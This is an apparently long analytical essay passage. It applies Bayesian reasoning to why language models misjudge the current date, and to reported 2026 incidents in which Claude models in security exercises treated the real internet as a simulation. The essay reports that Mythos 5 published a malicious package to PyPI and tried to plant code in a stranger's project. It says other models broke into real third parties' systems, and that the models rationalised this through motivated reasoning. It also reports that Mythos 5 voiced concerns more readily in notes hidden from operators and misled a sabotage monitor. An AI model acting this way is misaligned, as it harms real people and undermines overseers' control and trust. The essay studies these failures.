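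Search did not fully fix the problem. In February 2026 a user published extracts from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro with search available. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found the right answer, but in its reasoning it took news snippets from 2026 to suggest "alternate reality or satire". It treated the names of newer AI models as speculation. When its instructions gave the date as 12 February 2026, it took the date as a further sign that someone was testing it. The user reported that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted effort.

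### Why a model places itself too early

People keep writing about a year long after it ends. Suppose, for simplicity, that the text about any month appears evenly over the following two years. A model whose data stop at the end of January 2025 has seen half of what people will write about January 2024, but only 4% of what they will write about December 2024. The data contain so little about the last months before the cutoff that they seem to end earlier than they do.

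Real training data skew even further toward the past. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data run to December 2023, but the most frequent year in these phrases was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second.

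Models also misjudge where their own data end. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models for their cutoff dates, then compared the answers with the developers' declared dates. They also asked 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which each model's accuracy dropped. Of the 22 models whose developers declare a single cutoff date, 16 gave an earlier date and six gave the same date. Grok 4 answered late 2023, although its accuracy held up until late 2024. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021. Its declared cutoff is nearly three years later, though its accuracy had already dropped for events after September 2023.

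The time between training and use adds to this. The same 22 models were released between one and 14 months after their declared cutoffs, with a median of seven or eight months. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, about ten months after the January 2025 cutoff that Google gives for the Flash version. People then use a model for months or years. In mid-2026 Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose data end in August 2023. A model that assumes the present is the end of its training data will therefore always guess too early a date, and in almost every conversation it will be off by months.

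### Two measures of the current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. For the indirect measure, they gave the model the words "In 1960 there", substituting every year from 1950 to 2050, and found the first year at which a present or future verb became more probable than a past one. The direct measure averaged the model's answers to ten requests such as "As of today, what is the year?"

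Across 13 base models, the year implied by the verbs differed from the year of the data cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Asking base models for the year directly worked badly. The larger OLMo 2 model gave 2016 on average and the smaller one gave 2011, with answers that varied widely. After the first round of assistant training, both answered 2023 every time.

That answer, 2023, was the most frequent year in the examples used for assistant training, not an estimate of when someone would be using the model. The smaller model answered 2223 when van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in those examples, and 2021 when they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more.

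They then tried to change the year the model assumed by stating a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. They tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the smaller model that they had trained with such prompts named the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Editing the model's weights could change either measure but not both at once. Qwen3.5-27B did best among nine other models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. It always named the stated year, and its verbs matched that year 53% of the time.

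Most of those targets are decades or centuries from any date on which a model will be used, so the success rates understate how well an instruction might work for next year. The verb after "there" is also weak evidence of a belief. Still, the results show that a model can repeat the date it was given while other parts of its processing treat that date as the future. This would fit the February 2026 extracts, although van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini 3.

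### A credence for each year

A model without a clock can still estimate the date from what is generally known about models. Suppose it judges that its data end in the middle of 2024, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Pęzik and colleagues asked, although Google declares January 2025. Suppose also that release is equally likely to come 4, 7, 10 or 13 months after the data end, and that conversations are spread evenly over the 18 months after release. Averaging over the four delays gives these credences before the conversation starts:

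| 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The 18 months is a guess, and a longer period of use would make 2026 and 2027 more likely. But even this model, which dates its own data half a year too early, puts the probability that 2024 is over at about 97%.

Now a user shows the model a news story dated 2025. Suppose such stories appear in one conversation in 20 if the year is 2025 or later. If the year is 2024, any such story must be a hoax, fiction or a mistake, and suppose they appear in one conversation in 1,000. The Bayes factor in favour of "2025 or later" is then 0.05/0.001, or 50.

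| Starting point | Credence in "2025 or later" before the story | After one story | After three independent stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for the gap | 0.97 | 0.9994 | above 0.9999 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
| Almost sure it is 2024 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.93 |

One story is enough to convince a model that started out undecided about the year. If a model was almost sure it was 2024, the same story raises the probability it assigns to any other year only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, so it still answers 2024.

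A news story's date shows only the earliest the current date could be, since people also read old news. A model that allowed for the time between its training and its use would start with a credence of 0.11 that it was November or December 2025. If the story is genuine and dated 1 November 2025, the model can rule out all earlier dates. If people are also ten times as likely to show someone a story in the two months after it appears as at any later time, the model's credence in those two months rises to 0.70, with most of the rest in 2026. The model could then say that it was probably late 2025 and ask for the date.

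### How a suspected hoax absorbs the evidence

In the last row of the table, the model's credence in "it is 2024, and this is a hoax, fiction or a mistake" is 0.995 after it reads the story, although it expected such things in only one conversation in 1,000. The story needs some explanation, so a model that starts out nearly certain that it is 2024 can reach the accusation against Karpathy by correct arithmetic.

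Three independent stories would have convinced even this model. Karpathy showed it more than one item, but they all came from him. Someone who forges an article to win an argument will probably forge another when the first fails, so a second story is about as likely from a hoaxer as from an honest user. Its Bayes factor is therefore close to 1, and the credence stays at 0.005 however many articles follow. Freya's forty readings had the same weakness, because she took them all through one smeared lens.

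A model can keep this suspicion in check if the suspicion implies something that could turn out false. A user can forge an article but can't easily change what a search engine returns. Suppose independent search results always agree with a genuine story but agree with an invented one only once in 1,000 times. Results that agree then multiply the odds of "2025 or later" by 1,000, from 200 to 1 against to 5 to 1 in favour, a credence of 0.83. Gemini 3 changed its answer when it saw search results that agreed.

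By February 2026, Gemini 3's reasoning sometimes called the search results simulated too. No article or search result can count against the hypothesis that everything the model sees is invented, so the model has to estimate how probable that hypothesis was to begin with. If the year were still 2024, someone would have to have written a large, consistent body of news about 2026, including the names of products that did not yet exist, which is far less common than a user playing a joke.

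The model also treated whether it was being tested and what year it was as the same question. People who test a model in February 2026 usually use the real date and real search results, so even a model certain that it was being tested would have had little reason to think the year was 2024.

### A bad prior, made worse by bad likelihoods

Any diagnosis is partly guesswork, because nobody measured Gemini 3's credences and a model's written reasoning may not show what causes its answers. The main fault looks like a bad prior. The model treated the end of its training data as the present and gave almost no credence to the possibility that months had passed since then, as they normally do before anyone uses a model. That alone would make it insist that the year was 2024 and distrust Karpathy.

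Its likelihoods were probably wrong too. If the "giveaways" it found in real Wikipedia entries appear in 60% of forgeries and 50% of genuine entries about unfamiliar events, their Bayes factor in favour of forgery is only 1.2. The model made a similar mistake when it took surprising news for satire. Any real year contains events that would have seemed improbable beforehand, so a model that is a year out of date should expect surprises. One reader of the February extracts guessed that training models to resist manipulation by the text they read had made Gemini too quick to suspect deception. Such training could plausibly have that effect.

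Failing to consider a possibility is a weaker explanation for these errors. Gemini 2.5 left "the user is right" off its list, but unlike an agent undergoing awareness growth, it could have added that possibility without a new concept. Gemini 3 considered the possibility that the year was 2025 and argued against it.

Neither Bayesian conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning would have corrected the error. Bayesian conditioning on the exact text of the articles gives the figures in the table. A model that used Jeffrey conditioning and entered 0.005 as its credence that the articles were genuine would also end with a credence of about 0.005 in "2025 or later".

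The simplest remedy is to give the model the facts it lacks. Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers to add two lines to the instructions for Gemini 3 Flash: "Remember it is 2026 this year" and a statement that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The first line becomes false when the year ends unless someone updates it. The second stays true, but it helps only if the model also allows for the time that has passed since the cutoff. Google Cloud's guide to prompting Gemini 3 warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it takes to be fact, which is a reason to also give it a clock it can query. Even an accurate date doesn't help if the model treats it as part of a fiction. Later in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took a 2026 date as a sign that it was in a simulation.

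## Claude in misconfigured security exercises: signs that the internet was real

Anthropic set Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built it. Mythos 5 gave two reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. The clock showed 2026, and the model didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates. Both the date and the certificates were genuine.

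Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed three such incidents, and a longer Anthropic assessment published on 9 September added a fourth. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and the other three models broke into real third parties' systems. All four models had been assured of the same thing about the internet, but they described their surroundings differently.

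| Model | What it stated about its surroundings |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated |
| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised a real company near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise, though it never called them simulated |

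Early on, at its 81st action, Mythos 5 correctly took the bot protection on PyPI's registration page as a sign that the internet was real. At its next action, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real systems and "NOT okay", then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It never seriously reconsidered. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

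### Five signs or one

Suppose a model trusts its instructions enough to start with a credence of only 0.01 that it is on the real internet. It then meets five signs, such as a valid certificate, a bot check and a working payment page, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent given each hypothesis, the odds become

(1 : 99) × 3^5 = 243 : 99,

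which is a credence of 0.71. If all five amount to one sign, the odds are only 3 to 99, and the credence is about 0.03.

The signs could be dependent because of how people build simulations. A designer who copies PyPI's registration page will probably copy a payment page too, so in a simulation the second sign is less surprising after the first. If the first sign has a Bayes factor of 3 and each later one has a factor of 1.5, the five together have a factor of about 15, and the credence rises to 0.13. A model that stayed at a few per cent after five signs might therefore have reasoned well, if it had reason to think the signs came from one source.

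Those grounds were weak in Mythos 5's case. Its run lasted nearly 1,900 actions and brought it into contact with email providers, payment processors, a package registry and a security vendor's live database, which no single organisation runs. Many independent signs would have outweighed even a much lower prior. Anthropic's July review found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, gained unauthorised access to real systems. That figure leaves out any runs that reached the real internet harmlessly, so it probably understates how often a model is really online. With that figure as the prior, ten independent signs, each three times as likely if the internet is real than if it is simulated, would still raise the credence that it is real to 0.72.

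### What a perfect replica costs

After the machine it was supposed to attack shut down, the internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it might itself be in a future-dated, "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the world. No evidence could count against this explanation, because every certificate and every reply is exactly as likely in a perfect replica as on the real internet. Looking longer therefore can't help the model tell them apart. Evidence couldn't count against the hoax that Gemini 3 suspected either, for the same reason.

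A model pays for this protection in prior probability. Suppose it starts with credence 0.99 in some kind of simulation, and a share r of that credence is in perfect replicas. The signs are a third as likely in an ordinary simulation as on the real internet, and equally likely in a replica. After n independent signs, the total Bayes factor in favour of "real" is

1 / (r + (1 − r)/3^n).

This can never exceed 1/r.

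| Share of simulations that are perfect replicas | Credence in "real" after five signs | Highest credence that further signs can produce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | Approaches 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To have a credence of only 0.02 in "real" after five signs, the model would have to start by assuming that about half of all simulated exercises contain a perfect copy of the internet, but a security exercise normally contains a handful of machines. The usual mistake is to give an ordinary simulation a credence of 0.99, which is reasonable, and then reinterpret it as a perfect replica when the evidence arrives, without reducing the 0.99. This treats the replica as if it had been expected all along.

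An easier way to make a replica is to have a language model invent the result of every command. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, quote a simulated run in which Mythos 5 argued that no exercise could have GitHub's real certificate and key, so it had to be talking to the real GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The argument would be sound for a copied network, but here it led to the wrong answer because another model had made up the result of the certificate check.

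A model in 2026 should therefore assign a non-negligible probability to its surroundings being invented. But invented surroundings are rarely perfect. In AISI's simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Hundreds of results that are consistent with each other should also count as evidence that the surroundings are real, since someone inventing them would be likely to make a mistake somewhere.

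When a reply came back faster than a real connection would allow, the internal research model took this as a sign of a simulation, and when a service worked as the real one would, it concluded that the replica was faithful. If an agent's current credence equals the credence it expects to have after seeing the evidence, these two kinds of result can't both raise its credence in a simulation.

### Judging one output at a time

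Anthropic's diagnosis in September was biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions. Its best-known test used the tool outputs from Mythos 5's run, meaning the text returned when the model ran a command or opened a page. Researchers showed each output, without the preceding context, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. They then compared the answers with what Mythos 5 had written during the run.

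| | Outputs judged real when shown singly | Outputs judged real during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

In the run, Mythos 5 described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and took no position 27% of the time. The figures for the internal research model cover only the roughly 50,000 tokens in which it deliberated about the question. It judged 38% of the evidence to be a sign of a simulation and 24% to be ambiguous. When researchers replayed this stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

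Good reasoning would produce part of the gap, because the separate instances had not been told that there was no internet access. If one of them started at even odds, an output with a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of "real" would raise its credence in "real" to 0.75, and it would answer "real". A model in the run that started at 0.01 would reach 0.03 on the same output and answer "simulated". Both would have weighed the output correctly. The separate instances may also have overrated the output as evidence. As Anthropic pointed out in July, designers of security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that one has left the exercise.

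The prior explains why a model might keep calling its surroundings simulated, but it doesn't change whether a sign is evidence for or against that view. After reaching a probability of 0.03, a careful reasoner would note that a real internet had become about three times as likely as before, and would start from 0.03 when weighing the next sign. Mythos 5 usually went back to assuming that everything was simulated. Comparing single outputs can't measure that failure, so the way its answers changed over the run is more informative than the 79% and 1% figures.

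### Answers that moved the wrong way

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Language models graded the answers, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The percentages below are approximate.

| Point in the run | Answers admitting possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to uploading the package (action 70) | 88% |
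| Until about action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From the first summary (action 870), through publication of the package (action 1,400) | Near 0 |
| After the second summary (action 1,690) | 40%, settling at 30% |

The instructions can't explain this fall, because they were the same at action 70 as at action 1,400. Between those actions, the model saw hundreds more outputs, most of which looked real to separate instances of the same model. If it was weighing them properly, its credence that the internet was real should have risen, or at worst stayed level if it assumed a perfect replica.

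The summaries probably contributed. When a transcript grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary written by the model (compaction). A summary that mentions "the simulated internet" keeps the conclusion without the evidence for it, so the model can no longer trace the belief to its source if that source comes into doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues found words such as "persona" and "sim" in a summary from another incident and replaced them with neutral ones before running their experiments. The jump to 40% also came straight after a new summary, which is not itself evidence about the internet. This suggests that the summary's wording or omissions mattered.

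Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would read them. It admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked the ordinary question and 27% when asked for a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. Another possibility is that the word "private" prompts a confession, regardless of the model's credence. In either case, the prior doesn't explain the difference, because the reader's identity has no bearing on whether a server is real. A second comparison gave a weaker result, with admissions at 13% just after dangerous actions and 17% after others.

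The clearest exchange came at action 81, when a questioner asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real third-party infrastructure and it answered 5%. The questioner reminded it that it had said it would not take this step if the target were real, and asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%, or less. Moving from 5% to 2% requires evidence 2.6 times as likely in a simulation as on the real internet, and moving to 1% requires a factor of 5.2. The questioner gave no such evidence and only pointed out that the model's estimate conflicted with its action, which the model resolved by changing the estimate. Across all cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm and was asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

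The difference between a 5% and a 1% chance that the system is real hardly matters to the decision. If attacking a real system is 1,000 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, the model should stop once its credence in "real" exceeds 1 in 1,001, and both figures are well above that. Anthropic also names a second fault, recklessness, which is a willingness to pursue the task even when that could do harm. A model can have this fault even if its credences are accurate.

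### Changing the evidence

To separate the two faults, Anthropic edited the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue from the edited version. Anthropic did this at action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. Some edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and others added signs of a fake one.

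At action 67, the model wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of continuations, and signs of a real system raised this to about 88%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations either way. At action 58, it did so in 74 to 89% of continuations, whichever signs it saw. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

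This result is easy to overstate, because a model can write that something might be real while giving it only a 5% chance. When researchers asked at the end of these continuations whether real people or systems might be affected, the model said yes in 10% of cases without added signs, 17% with signs of a real system and 3% with signs of a fake one. The error bars are wide, and those for the first two figures overlap. The signs may have changed what the model mentioned much more than how likely it thought it was that the system was real. That would mean it gave strong evidence too little weight. If its estimate instead rose with the evidence, it ignored a real risk.

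Mythos 5 did change its behaviour when researchers added one unambiguous line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never uploaded the package by its original route, and in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This is consistent with Mythos 5 having relied on the hypothesis that the host was a replica, since the added line directly contradicts that hypothesis, while ordinary signs of realism could also appear in a replica. The result also counts against the view that Mythos 5 didn't care whether its targets were real.

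The internal research model behaved similarly. In the original run, it stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, and never when researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. When they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. When it saw only unambiguous evidence of the real internet, it interpreted that evidence correctly and left the real targets alone, but it always went on to search for other targets that might be simulated.

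Opus 4.7's doubtful belief was that it had permission. When asked, it said that its target was a real operating company 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. A registration record showing that the business was several years old did not change its actions, since it already accepted that the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted against the site from 69% to 23%, mostly for reading pages, and a firmer note from the operator reduced this to zero. On average, it estimated a 25% probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, but it had not tried to find out. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that nobody had.

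### A similar case with the internet left on

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project while calling the project's maintainer a simulated persona. Because the access was deliberate, an accidental internet connection can't excuse these actions.

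Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulator and added statements to the model's summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope once about four of these statements had been added. With 16 statements, it still continued the attack in every sample. When a section with instructions not to attack was also added, it continued in three of 25 samples.

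Most of the other models that AISI tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions, but its size depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others.

The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of justification Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which they judged clearly invalid. Most fail because the evidence they cite has a Bayes factor of about 1. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for a Claude coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 21%, it cited the match between the project's subject and the theme of the exercise. Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme, so a match was to be expected whether or not the maintainer was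 real. It ignored how the evidence had been selected, which is the same error as ignoring how a colleague chose which log line to show.

Other justifications were circular. Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer could not be an outsider because an exercise would never require attacking one, but this assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument pointed towards a simulation, and the researchers saw none for the opposite conclusion. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the attractiveness of a conclusion affects how the model argues for it. The count could be somewhat lopsided because people who already know the right answer may notice bad arguments for the wrong one more readily. But Mythos 5 also gave such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which a lack of ability can't explain.

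### Weak signals from inside the model

A model's writing may not match its internal state, so Anthropic also looked at activations. A natural language autoencoder turns these into a written description. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation and at 8.2% of positions in comparable text.

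Neither result is strong evidence, because the first tool can produce made-up details and the second gives only a score for each word. Like a model's own reports of tampering, the 19% is of little use without a false-alarm rate, which here would come from runs in which the model really is in a simulation.

The first tool also consistently described Mythos 5's answers as rationalisations in 103 of 2,430 cases (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes a possible harmless explanation, that the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated and the tool was simply describing the text. For the internal research model, the tool found rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model continued, but did not reliably find it in answers in which the model stopped. The same explanation fits this difference, because an answer in which the model stops contains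 no argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these findings as weak support for a conclusion based on other experiments.

### Where the bias might come from

A strong expectation of being in a simulation is partly a correct lesson from training. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that expects one during training will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake, which was true. A prior formed this way would be too high in an exercise accidentally connected to the internet, but it would be an honest mistake.

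Two further results suggest that motivation to finish the task also plays a part. Anthropic had trained another version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of environments meant to teach it appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. This version averaged about 2.8 in tests of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. Permission to stop had a similar effect on the internal research model. Such permission gives no evidence about whether the internet is real, but it removes an incentive to treat it as fake. When told that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the offer came after it had deliberated about the internet, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

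Newer models drew better conclusions from the same transcript. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged in about 65% of answers that the systems were real, while Mythos 5 rarely did. Both saw the same false assurance, so the assurance alone didn't make the wrong conclusion inevitable. But the two models may have learned different priors in training, and models may judge another's reasoning more fairly than their own, as people often do.

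### From what a model says to what it believes

In July, Anthropic wrote that the false assurance had led its models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company, though the later replays suggest that this was luck.

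Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) took an intermediate position, suggesting that the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that preserved their original belief, but that the false assurance may also have made them doubt what they saw. By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and it withdrew the inference behind its July account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The same caution applies to a model's admission of possible harm in a private note, which is also only something the model said. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

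An automated monitor made much the same mistake as the July report. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. It had accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report from August, so it is not an independent check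 on these experiments.

In the meantime, Anthropic advises testers to phrase limits as instructions. "You do not have internet access" can turn out to be false, and a model that finds a connection then has to decide whether the statement is wrong or the connection isn't real. "You should not access the internet" applies in either case. The model still has to keep attending to the instruction. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own activity had followed.
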